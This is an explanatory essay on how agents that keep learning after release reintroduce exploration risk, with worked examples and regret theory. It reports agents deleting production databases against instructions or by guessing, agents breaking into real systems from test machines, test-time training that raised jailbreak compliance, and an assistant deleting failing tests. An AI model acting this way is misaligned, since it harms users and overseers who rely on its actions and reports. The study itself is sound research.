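# Learning from deployment and the return of exploration risk

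## Exploration, simulated training and frozen models

Exploration risk is the danger that a system that learns by trial and error will do serious damage during a trial. It is an old concern in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. Such a program has to try actions before it can predict their results, and some mistakes can't be undone. The language models behind today's AI agents have mostly avoided this problem because developers train them by trial and error in simulated environments, then release them in a fixed form. Researchers are now working on agents that keep learning after release. Here, learning from deployment means any lasting change in a released system's behaviour that results from its own interactions in use.

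### A known remedy and an untried one

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and acts on it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test worlds from DeepMind, uses the standard formal version, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function R. At each step the agent observes the state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state and receives the number R(s, a). The agent's policy is the rule, fixed or changing, that it uses to choose actions, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward. In a language-model agent, the policy is stored mainly in the weights, the billions of numbers in the neural network that determine how likely each next word or command is, given the text so far.

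Suppose an agent maintains a company's server, and the web service on it occasionally hangs. Restarting the service always works until the next hang, but causes ten minutes of downtime. The agent could instead edit a configuration file, which it has never tried. The edit has a 50% chance of working, which would reduce the downtime from each later hang to two minutes. If it fails, the agent loses thirty minutes and goes back to restarting the service. Restarting is exploitation, which means using what the agent already knows. Editing the file is exploration, which means taking an action whose results the agent can't yet predict, so that those results can change its later behaviour.

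Whether the agent should try the edit or restart depends on how long it will be able to use what it learns. For a single hang, the edit takes 16 minutes on average (half of 2 plus half of 30) and the restart takes 10, so the agent should restart. Over a hundred hangs, restarting every time takes 1,000 minutes. Trying the edit once and then keeping whichever remedy is faster takes either 200 or 1,020 minutes, an average of 610. An agent that never explores would not discover that it was losing an average of 390 minutes.

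Trying the edit looks so good in this calculation because the worst result is half an hour of downtime. The calculation changes fundamentally if the edit has a small chance of wiping a customer database that has no backup. A failed trial would no longer be a one-time loss after which the agent goes back to restarts, because there might be no service left to restart. Such an action is irreversible, meaning that neither the agent nor the people in charge of it can restore the earlier situation.

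### Safe exploration as a research problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contains the best-known statement of the difficulty. The paper lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning. One is safe exploration, which means ensuring that an agent's exploratory actions do not have bad or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

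"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classes unsafe exploration among the problems that arise even when the designer has chosen the right objective. The reward function may heavily penalise a cleaning robot for putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, but this doesn't help the first time, because the robot has not yet encountered the penalty.

Amodei and colleagues point out that a bad action in a video game does limited damage, such as losing the agent some points. Outside the game, a bad action may destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave, and common exploration methods don't take this into account. With one of them, epsilon-greedy, the agent usually takes the best-known action but takes a random one with some small probability. If that probability is one in a hundred and the available commands on a server include one that erases the disk, the agent will eventually run it.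 Another method, R-max, treats an unexplored action as though it led to the highest possible reward until experience shows otherwise, which gives the agent a reason to try the erase command. Amodei and colleagues suspected that more sophisticated methods, which pursue one exploratory plan over many steps, could do even more harm, since a coherent bad plan may get further than random actions.

But it often takes very little knowledge to tell which experiments are dangerous. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know almost nothing about tigers to see that the book is safer. The puzzle is how to give a learning agent that kind of judgement.

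Engineers of the time mostly avoided the problem by hard-coding safe behavior. For example, a robot helicopter could learn to fly by trial and error while a fixed routine took over and gained altitude whenever it came too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues argued that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, but that nobody could list everything that might go wrong for an agent running a power grid. They discussed several more general remedies, including human checks on risky actions and practice in simulation, but cautioned that some exploration in the real world will "probably always be necessary" because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly.

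Leike and colleagues turned the problem into a test. In their island world a robot must walk to a goal without touching the water, which breaks it. The agent receives a running measure of its distance from the water and has to keep that number above zero during learning as well as afterwards. That last condition is what makes the task one of safe exploration; plenty of algorithms can learn to avoid water by falling into it often enough. One of the two algorithms they ran, Rainbow, began training by acting entirely at random in nearly all of the test worlds, and brought the share of random actions down to one percent over 900,000 steps. Nobody would accept that schedule on a real island with a real robot. It was acceptable here because the program put the world back to its starting configuration at the start of every episode, and no episode lasted more than a hundred steps. (Language models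 have since taken tests of this family too. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) found that none of its baseline methods reached safe behaviour consistently.)

### From text to the sandbox

Language-model agents are trained differently, starting with a stage much like reading the book about tigers. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting text. Anthropic lists the training data for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in their June 2026 system card as public information from the internet, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The model takes no actions at this stage, so it can't break anything. But it learns from many reports by people who did act, including people who erased a production database and wrote about it afterwards.

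Developers then usually train the model on examples of good behaviour before any trial and error starts. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, puts the stages for a web-browsing agent in a fixed order: imitation of good examples, then training on preferred and rejected actions, then reinforcement learning. One reason for this order is that reinforcement learning has nothing to grade until the model can produce a valid attempt. Starting with imitation also greatly reduces exploration risk, because the agent skips the long phase of random actions that Rainbow went through. But the model cannot learn from reading or imitation what no one has written about, such as whether a particular configuration change will work on a particular server.

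To explore, an agent has to try actions, and developers have it do so in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that they can create in seconds and discard. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single trial runs at Amazon. The system starts a sandbox containing a software project with a known fault. The agent runs commands and edits files over many turns. When it stops, the training program extracts its changes, applies them to a fresh copy of the project in a second sandbox, and runs tests there to determine the reward. The program then releases both sandboxes.

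The reward changes the policy through comparison. In the method Amazon uses, group relative policy optimisation, the model attempts the same task several times, and the trainer measures each attempt against the group:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

An attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely in future, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is 0.25. Each pass then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every attempt scores the average and the model learns nothing from the batch. The method therefore needs attempts that differ, which it gets because the model picks each next word partly by chance. Language model training still involves an enormous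 amount of exploration, in places where failures do almost no harm.

Yan and colleagues report using 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that one production unit of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's platform serves about 3 million sandboxes a day for training and evaluation combined. They also report that ordinary commands, issued with no intent to do damage, crashed machines during training. Each crash would have been an incident if it had happened on a customer's server.

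Failures in simulated training do little harm because the environment can be reset. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training language models, saves a fully prepared environment once and restores it for every trial, so nothing an agent does in one attempt carries over to the next. In *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), as tasks became less reversible, every method that learned without resets, including those designed for safety, ended up stuck in an irreversible trap, while learners with resets carried on. Verma argues that agents should always be trained in a sandbox because an agent's "entire job is to explore", including actions that its developers never anticipated. If such an agent had access to a live delete button, it might press it ten thousand times overnight.

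A reset reverses only what happened inside the sandbox. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026), which trains agents to recover from dead ends by returning to earlier states of a game, warns against treating this as a way to reverse the consequences of actions in real systems. The sandbox is also a simplification, as the 2016 caveat suggests. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates phones and computers. Its developers could run 10,000 sandboxes in parallel, but found that these "cannot fully capture" changing apps, permission requests, pop-ups and network failures. They therefore built a second training environment from more than 100 physical phones with real applications, and added a confirmation step for payments and other sensitive operations. Some real-world exploration has thus already returned to training, under supervision.

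### What the freeze removes

After training, the developer stops changing the model's weights, saves them as a checkpoint (a stored version that people can test, release or restore), has that checkpoint tested, and releases it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The model learns only before its release, when no users are talking to it. A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same from its release until the developer's next release.

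Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe a standard picture in which such a model also carries nothing from one interaction to the next. The same input then produces the same output probabilities for every user and on every date. They write the system's output to an input x as a draw from p(· | z, x), where z is its internal state. In a fully frozen system, z keeps the value it had at release. Many products already depart from this picture by storing notes between sessions without changing the weights.

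Freezing an agent does not prevent risky actions. A frozen agent with access to a real server can still run a command it has never run there before and destroy the database. This is why Verma wants limits on what a released agent may do and a human's confirmation before risky steps. Freezing does prevent the agent from accumulating lessons. If it discovers on Monday that the configuration change works, then on Tuesday, in a new session with no stored notes, it will go back to restarting the service. Anything bad it learned on Monday is lost too.

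The drawback of freezing models, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026), is that in practice a deployed agent is as capable on its last day as on its first. Experience from use can still reach the model, but only through the developer, who may collect feedback, train a new version and test it before anyone depends on it. Much current safety practice relies on having that time to test. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) observes that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single base model that does not change.

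### Harm from the trial and harm from the lesson

The sandbox guards against harm from the trial, which is damage that an exploratory action does by itself, whatever the agent learns from it. The wiped database is an example, since it would be just as bad if the agent immediately forgot the episode. Freezing the model guards against harm from the lesson, which is later damage caused by a bad habit or false belief that the agent kept from its experience.

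An agent can learn a harmful lesson from a trial in which nothing went wrong. Suppose it skips the backup before a repair, the repair succeeds, and the service is restored four minutes sooner than usual. If the agent keeps the shortcut, it will skip the backup on the next fifty servers, and on one of them the repair will fail. A reviewer who looked only at the first repair would have seen a good result.

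In their 2016 account of safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues mainly discuss the harm an agent can do while trying out actions. Harm from what the agent learns is closer to other problems on their list, such as their worry that strategies a robot learned while cleaning an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. For a frozen model trained in a sandbox, the two harms are handled separately, because the trials happen where they can do little damage and what the model learns is tested before release. An agent that learns in use has neither safeguard by default. It may store notes on past tasks, adjust its weights on the current task, or be trained repeatedly on users' reactions, and in each case the trials involve real users and real systems. The question is whether such agents bring back the old danger of exploration, and which of the two harms come with it.

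## Ways of learning after release, and which of them are exploration

An agent that learns that a configuration edit works can store the lesson in its current conversation, in a file, or in its weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify learning after release by where the lesson is stored. The location affects how long the lesson lasts and how hard it is to remove, but it does not show whether the agent had to try anything dangerous to learn it, so that needs a separate test.

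### Where a system keeps what it learns

In-context continual learning, which Pacchiardi and colleagues label CL1, lasts for one session. A session is everything that happens inside one context window, the text a model can read at once. When the server agent runs a command and gets an error message, the message joins the text from which the model produces its next command. This changes the agent's behavior without changing its weights. The agent loses the lesson when the session closes because the lesson was stored only in that text.

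In storage-based continual learning (CL2), the system can write to a store outside the model and read from it later. The agent might write "the edit works on this machine" in a file on Monday and read it on Tuesday. Chatbot memory features work this way, and so do skill files, which hold instructions for recurring jobs. CL2 also includes retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents and paste relevant passages into the model's input.

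Parameter-based continual learning (CL3) changes the system itself after release, usually its weights but sometimes the way an agent's components fit together. One product can combine all three levels. Its developer can keep separate notes or weights for each user, or pool everyone's experience. With pooling, a mistaken lesson from one customer's server reaches all the other customers.

A single notation covers the three levels. The system's internal state after turn t of session s is z(s, t), which can contain the conversation so far, the stored notes, the weights and anything else the system carries forward. At each turn the system receives an input x and produces an output y, and the environment returns feedback r. An update rule, written U here, turns these into the next state:

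new z = U(old z, x, y, r)

The system still draws its output from p(· | z, x), so a change in z can change the answer to the same question. In a frozen system, z(s, t) = z(0, 0) for every s and t.

That standard is so strict that a chatbot fails it by taking the user's first message into account when it answers the second, because the first message has become part of z. A frozen model only has to keep its weights fixed, so it can be part of a system that learns, such as one whose notes grow every day.

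Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as continual learning. A post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative excludes memory, under the heading "This Is Not RAG or Memory" (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation). It argues that when a chatbot recalls a user's name, it is looking up stored text, which someone can delete if it turns out to be harmful. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights, which the post compares to brain surgery.

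*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks in which later assignments build on earlier ones, takes the opposite view. It defines learning as an update from (θ, s) to (θ′, s′) based on experience e, where θ is the weights and s is whatever the agent's software stores outside them. An agent has therefore learned even if only s changes. All 17 systems in the exam ran this way, with fixed weights and notes or skills that carried over between tasks. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe that the field now largely frames continual learning as context management, which means choosing what text to give an unchanged model.

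Pacchiardi and colleagues use an even broader definition, which includes learning within a session. But they exclude new developer releases and one-off fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) requested by a user, because neither is a continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience.

The Oxford boundary is based on ease of repair, which is a good reason to treat weight changes as a harder problem but a weaker reason to leave memory out. If an agent skips a backup, the customer loses the same data whether the habit came from a note or a weight change. Deleting a note helps only if someone knows which one to delete. Weight changes are also not quite as permanent as the comparison with surgery suggests, since a developer who has kept an earlier checkpoint can restore it, though this loses every useful lesson learned since. Learning from deployment, meaning a lasting change in behaviour,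 therefore includes both stored notes and weight changes that the system keeps. It excludes lessons that vanish with the session, although the actions that produced them can still do damage.

### A test for exploration

A chatbot that stores the fact that a user is vegetarian has learned something lasting without trying anything. To count as exploring, a system has to meet three conditions:

1. It varies its actions, so that in similar situations it does not always do the same thing.
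2. It cannot predict the effects of those actions in the world.
3. The outcomes change what it does later.

In the notation above, the first condition means that p(· | z, x) gives more than one action y a non-negligible probability. The second means that the state z does not contain enough information to predict the feedback r. The third means that different feedback would produce a different new state, which would lead to different actions.

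The server agent's first configuration edit meets all three conditions. An agent that always restarts the service fails the first. One that picks at random between two equivalent wordings for a log entry varies its actions but fails the second, because it can already predict what both will do. A script that sends random commands to a server and discards the replies fails the third. It may wreck the server, but it isn't exploring, because nothing that happens can affect what it does next.

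An agent can explore without curiosity or a plan to experiment. It has still explored if its commands vary only by chance and it stores the results.

The test also counts a great deal of harmless activity as exploration. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) has a set of labels for the steps in an agent's work, including "exploratory". This label covers looking around an unfamiliar system and checking a file that may turn out to be irrelevant. It also covers a failed command if the failure reveals something, such as a missing tool, and the agent adapts. Repeated attempts at an approach the agent has already ruled out get the label "noisy" instead. Most of these exploratory steps could not hurt anyone. How dangerous an exploratory action is depends on the worst thing it might do, which the three conditions do not cover.

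### Passive and active learning

Learning is passive when the data would have arrived whatever the system did, and active when the system's own actions determine the data. A server agent that reads nightly logs of repairs by human engineers is learning passively. If it carries out the repairs itself and records the results, it is learning actively. If it then always restarts the server and never tries editing the configuration, it will collect plenty of data on restarts and none on configuration edits.

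The literature uses "passive" and "active" in several ways. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, applies them to changes in the environment. A change is passive if it happens independently of the agent's behaviour and active if the behaviour influences it. In a passive setting, the next task k′ depends only on the current task k, with probability p(k′ | k). In an active setting, it also depends on the state s and the agent's action a, with probability p(k′ | s, a, k). According to the review, the clear majority of experiments use passive settings, although a mixture of the two is most like real applications.

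Pacchiardi and colleagues cite this distinction but draw it differently. They call the case passive when users react to a system's outputs, and active when the system chooses its own next input, for instance by deciding which tool to call. Under the review's definition, the setting is already active when a user reacts to the system. It is also active under the definition used here, because a different reply would have drawn a different reaction.

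Active learners can correct themselves in a way that passive ones can't. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) borrows the design of a 1963 psychology experiment. In that experiment, two young animals received the same visual experience, but only the one that controlled the movement producing it learned to see properly. The 2021 version replaced the animals with two neural networks learning Atari video games. One network played, while the other trained on the same data in the same order and chose moves only when the researchers tested it.

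The passive network generally failed to learn from the same data that had been enough for its twin. Across 57 games, the two networks rated different moves best in more than three quarters of situations on average. Ostrovski and colleagues trace this mainly to moves that the player rarely made. The data contain little about such moves, so the passive network's estimates of their value are sometimes far too high. If the player overestimated a move, it would make that move, score badly and lower its estimate. The passive network doesn't play, so it can't correct its estimates this way. It did relatively better when the player acted more randomly, because the data then covered more of the bad moves.

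In a second version, the passive network began as an exact copy of a trained player. The researchers froze the player, let it keep playing, and trained the copy on the results. The copy quickly got worse in all but the easiest games, even though it played well at the start and was learning from its own former behaviour. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) also pairs active and passive learners this way, and describes active practice as a way for an agent to correct itself by learning from its own mistakes.

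These were small game-playing networks that estimated the value of each move. Language models learn differently enough that the effect can't be assumed to be the same size in them. But the cause applies beyond these networks, because a log contains no results for actions that nobody took. A model's beliefs about those actions therefore go unchecked. This makes exploration awkward for safety, since the same trials that would correct a false belief can also do damage.

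Agents may also come to direct more of their own learning. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks them in five tiers by how much they do so. Current products such as Claude Cowork and Codex have the predefined memory routines of the lowest tier, and show signs of the second because they can choose what to retain. An agent on the fourth tier would design and carry out its own investigations, so its job would include experiments that nobody else had planned.

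### Six cases

The three conditions classify systems differently from the CL1 to CL3 levels. An agent can explore while its weights stay fixed, and updating them does not necessarily involve exploration.

| System | Varies its actions? | Effects in the world it can't predict? | Outcomes change later behaviour? | Harm from the trial | Harm from the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent trying commands in one session | Yes | Yes | Until the session ends | Yes | Within the session only |
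| Test-time training on the prompt alone | No | No | No outcomes to learn from | No | Brief, unless the system keeps the change |
| Sampling many answers and training on the majority | Yes | No | The vote does | No | Yes |
| Memory agent that keeps what worked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Online training on users' reactions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quarterly release trained on old logs | Not during training | Not during training | In the next release | Not during training | Yes, though testers can look for it first |

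**Test-time training on the prompt.** Test-time training adjusts a model's weights on the task at hand, which in the simplest case is just reading a text. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), the model adjusts a small set of its weights as it reads the prompt, to get better at predicting each next word. This is purely passive learning, because every word was in the prompt before the model started. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), the adjusted weights also return to their old values after each document. A prompt full of falsehoods could still distort the model's answer to it, but the system hasn't tried out any action and doesn't keep what it learned. *Continual Learning Exam* counts test-time training as continual learning only when the useful changes persist in later interactions.

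**Training on the majority answer.** In test-time reinforcement learning, the model varies its behaviour by answering the same question many times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Answers that match the majority earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. Suppose 40 of 64 attempts at a maths problem give 12 and the other 24 give 15. Training then makes 12 more likely, even if the right answer is 15. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the wrong answer gets a larger share of the next vote, which makes the incorrect training signal look more reliable. False majorities are also much more common on hard questions.

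None of these answers has to reach a user or a server before the vote, so the attempts themselves hurt nobody, but the model can still learn harmful behaviour from them. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. The researchers mixed jailbreak prompts, which are written to get harmful answers out of a model, into a stream of maths problems. Training mostly reinforced whatever the model already tended to do. For one small model, the share of harmful answers to one type of jailbreak rose from 82% to 94%, while for another type it fell from 36% to 2%. That was the only rise among the fifteen combinations of five models and three types of jailbreak, so the usual effect was more refusal. More worryingly, when the researchers mixed in ordinary, harmless instructions instead, all three models they report on became more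 willing to answer harmful requests, which they put down to the training rewarding compliance in general. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and training on maths problems alone changed little.

**Storing successful procedures.** A memory agent that acts on a real server, observes the result and stores the procedure that worked meets all three conditions, even though its weights don't change. The trial puts the server at risk, and the stored procedure puts later customers at risk because it may be wrong even when the trial went well, as with the skipped backup. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that language agents overgeneralise from benign interactions, so an agent can learn a bad lesson without an attack or a failure.

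**Training on users.** With online reinforcement learning, the system learns from people, whose responses it cannot predict. A coding assistant might suggest repairing a failing test or deleting it. Some users will accept the deletion because it removes the error message, and the developer's training program may score their acceptance as a success. Those users have already suffered whatever harm the trial does. If the next version suggests deletion more often, everyone who uses it is exposed to the same risk.

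In a **quarterly release**, a developer collects three months of logs, trains a new version on them, tests it and releases it. Pacchiardi and colleagues would not count this as continual learning, and no model acts on the world during the training. But the logs record what the previous version did to real users, so the sequence of releases learns actively even though each new model learns passively. The loop is the same as in online training, except that the interval is longer and, more importantly, leaves time for testing. Shortening the interval to a day would not change whether the whole loop meets the three conditions, but it would remove most of the time for testing.

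The Atari experiments suggest another worry about old logs. A new version that starts from its predecessor's weights and trains on its predecessor's actions resembles the copy whose play deteriorated. If it learns something false about an action the old version never took, training on the logs cannot correct the error. Unless the tests happen to include that action, the new version may first try it after release.

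### The argument in steps

The case that learning from deployment brings back exploration risk has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Trying actions with unknown effects can do harm that nobody can undo.
2. Simulated training and frozen weights have contained this danger in language models.
3. Agents that learn in use make their trials on real systems and people, and carry the lessons forward.
4. Existing safety checks examine the model as it was at release and don't cover what it learns afterwards.
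5. Exploration risk therefore returns with agents that learn in use.

Some trials can do permanent harm, but the chance of a mistake is a poor guide to which ones. *CASEL* (2026), which proposes a way to decide how closely to check each of an agent's actions, compares a search that only reads data with a transfer that no one can reverse. Both may have a 20% chance of error. If a failed search wastes one second and a wrong transfer costs $50,000, the expected losses are a fifth of a second and $10,000. A check that stops the agent only when it is uncertain would treat the two actions alike.

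Trials and lessons both move into the world in some of the six systems, including the memory agent and online training on users. Majority training moves only the lesson, and test-time training on a prompt moves neither. When both move, the agent also loses the protection of resets. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, describe an agent that learns throughout a single life without resets. They point out that its current policy also determines what evidence it encounters, so failing to explore now can limit its ability to adapt later.

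The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that a safety test result is valid only until the next update, which may be minutes away for a model that learns from every conversation. A developer could in principle test again after every change, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider that infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and separately for each user. Learning undermines checks on an agent's actions less than it undermines tests of the model. For example, a rule that no agent may delete a database without a human's approval works the same way whatever the agent has learned, provided the agent can't get around it.

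### Frozen agents already explore

A frozen agent that tries commands on a real server already meets the three conditions until its session ends, and an irreversible command does its damage at once. This is an objection to the premise that simulation and freezing contained the danger.

Plenty of evidence shows that frozen agents do damage. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, including a coding agent on the platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry separates actual harm from exploits that researchers only demonstrated, because mixing the two would exaggerate the damage. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents as controlled tests. Of the 72 with real harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, an agent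 was doing its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a database shared with other systems.

An agent can also miss a hazard without exploring, as when it confidently mistakes a live database for a test copy. The deletion at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, shows how hard it can be to tell such a mistake from exploration. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 erased the company's production database and its backups with a single call to the hosting provider, causing a 30-hour outage. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the agent had run into a mismatched credential and deleted a storage volume to fix it. The company eventually recovered the data. When the founder asked for an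 explanation, the agent's reply included the words "I guessed instead of verifying", according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, the agent took an action whose effects it couldn't predict in order to finish a task, not to learn something.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) would call this premature exploitation, meaning that the agent acts on prior knowledge before learning enough about the particular environment. It found that agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks behave narrowly and repetitively in unfamiliar settings. It proposes more exploration, in a separate phase where the agent uses a fixed number of interactions to learn about the environment before starting the task. The PocketOS agent could have used such a phase to check what the credential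 gave access to and whether anyone was using the volume. Some of the incidents behind the objection may therefore come from too little harmless exploration.

Even so, the objection succeeds against the premise as it stands. Simulation kept training trials away from real systems, but not always. *AI Safety* (2026) recounts three incidents in which misconfigured test machines were still connected to the internet and agents broke into real organisations' systems. Freezing prevented lessons from accumulating. Neither measure protected against trials within a session after release, which required the permission limits and human confirmation that Verma recommends. Harm from trials was therefore present all along, so its presence in learning agents would not be a return.

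The argument still holds in a narrower form, because a lasting memory changes how often a trial is worth making. In the server agent's case, always restarting takes 10n minutes over n hangs, while trying the edit once takes 6n + 10 on average, so the trial saves time only if there are at least three hangs. An agent that meets one hang per session and forgets everything afterwards should therefore never try the edit, no matter how many sessions it runs. With a notes file, the same agent should try it if it expects at least three hangs in total. Current language-model agents don't make this calculation, but a developer who rewarded performance over many sessions would be training them towards the same answer.

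Memory can also reduce the harm. Suppose an agent works on a thousand servers and on 1% of them tries a command that wipes the logs. A frozen agent will damage about ten servers because it doesn't remember earlier failures. An agent that writes down the first failure and reads the note afterwards will damage only one.

When a shortcut nearly always works, however, an agent that remembers successes can cause more failures than a frozen one. Suppose the shortcut fails on one server in a hundred, and the frozen agent tries it on 1% of a thousand servers. It will use the shortcut about ten times and most likely cause no failures, since the expected number is 0.1. An agent that remembers successes will adopt the shortcut after the first one and use it on roughly nine hundred more servers. About nine of those will fail if the damage is discovered too late to correct the agent's note, as with a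 missing backup.

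## Why trial and error fails when mistakes cannot be undone

Many theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that an agent will learn to act well. Nearly all of them assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. That is true in a video game or a sandbox, but not on a server with the only copy of a database. When some mistakes cannot be undone, an agent that keeps exploring on its own eventually makes a disastrous one, and all the known ways to prevent this rely on knowledge that the agent did not get from its own trials.

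### Regret and recovery

Theorists usually judge a learning agent by its regret, which is the reward it misses because it has to learn. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define the regret after T steps as

regret(T) = T × ρ* − R(T)

where ρ* is the average reward per step under the best possible policy and R(T) is the reward the agent actually collected. Some regret is unavoidable, so the usual goal is sublinear regret, meaning that the total grows more slowly than the number of steps. If the regret after T steps is √T, the agent has lost 100 units of reward after 10,000 steps and 1,000 units after a million. Its average loss per step has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001. It may go on making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

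Trial and error works only if the agent can get back to a good position after a mistake. This is always possible in an ergodic environment, where the agent can eventually reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that most physical systems are not ergodic, because they would break before the agent had explored a reasonable amount. The paper also shows that restricting an agent to policies guaranteed to preserve ergodicity is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. It contributes an efficient method that stays safe but may explore less well than it could.

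Jaksch and colleagues proved a bound on regret that depends on how easily the agent can recover from mistakes. The bound uses the diameter D, which is the average number of steps the best policy needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. With S states and A actions, their algorithm's regret over T steps is at most about D × S × √(A × T), leaving out constants and logarithms. If the agent can restore a crashed service in 20 steps, a bad trial loses it roughly 20 steps of reward. If it wipes a database that has no backup, no policy can return it to the earlier state, so D is infinite and the bound no longer limits regret.

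The regret itself can then grow in proportion to the number of steps, T. Suppose that a good policy earns 1 per step, and that the agent's first trial has a 10% chance of ruin, a state that it can never leave and in which it earns nothing. Its expected regret is at least about 0.1 × T, so later good behaviour cannot bring the average regret per step below about 0.1.

Theorists have other ways of assuming that mistakes are recoverable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) lists two common ones, resetting the agent at the start of every episode and limiting how bad a single reward can be. Sandbox training relies on resets, so the standard theory fits a language model in training fairly well, but it stops applying when the same model works on a customer's server.

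### Rare trials still add up

An obvious remedy is to explore less and less often. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, so that it always explores at step 1, half the time at step 2, and one time in a thousand at step 1,000. Each trial has a 10% chance of ruin. The probability that the agent survives T steps is

(1 − 0.1/1) × (1 − 0.1/2) × (1 − 0.1/3) × … × (1 − 0.1/T)

The table compares this agent with a more cautious one that explores with probability 1/t². The numbers of trials are what each schedule would produce if the agent survived throughout.

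| Steps | Expected trials, 1/t | Survival, 1/t | Expected trials, 1/t² | Survival, 1/t² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 47% | 1.6 | 84% |
| 1 million | 14.4 | 24% | 1.6 | 84% |
| 1 billion | 21.3 | 12% | 1.6 | 84% |

The first agent makes only about 14 trials in a million steps, but it has a 76% chance of ruining itself in that time. Its chance of survival roughly halves each time the number of steps grows a thousandfold. This decline is slow, but the chance of survival approaches zero because the expected number of trials grows without limit.

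The cautious agent's chance of survival stays near 84% however long it runs. But its expected number of trials stays below two, including the one it always makes at step 1. Half of such agents would never explore again after that first trial, so in practice this agent has stopped learning.

Changing the schedule can't solve this as long as every trial carries the same chance of ruin. Either the expected number of trials is unlimited and ruin is certain, or it is limited and the agent eventually stops exploring. The solution is to make the trials safer. If the agent explores with probability 1/t and the chance of ruin per trial also shrinks, from 10% to 10%/t, its chance of ruin at each step is the same as the cautious agent's. Its chance of survival is therefore also 84%, but with an unlimited number of trials. However, the agent needs a way to learn which trials to avoid without being ruined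 by them.

### A theorem about curiosity

The calculation assumes a fixed schedule and a fixed danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a much more general result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their agent can use its whole history to choose its actions, and its environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The environment never restarts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value V of a policy is the expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

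An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

V*(history) − V^π(history) → 0, with probability 1

Here V* is the highest value any policy could achieve from that history onwards. The requirement is weak in one respect, because it compares the agent only with what is possible from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap meets it, since the best policy inside the trap does just as badly. Sublinear regret is more demanding, because it compares the agent with what was possible from the beginning. Researchers already knew that agents built for sublinear regret fall into traps where traps exist. The new result is that pursuing the weaker goal also leads to disaster.

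The theorem assumes that, in the true environment, no course of action brings the value arbitrarily close to 1, which would mean permanent near-maximal reward. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. If it holds, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that from some time on, the agent never gets a recognisable opportunity to give the event even a small fixed chance of happening.

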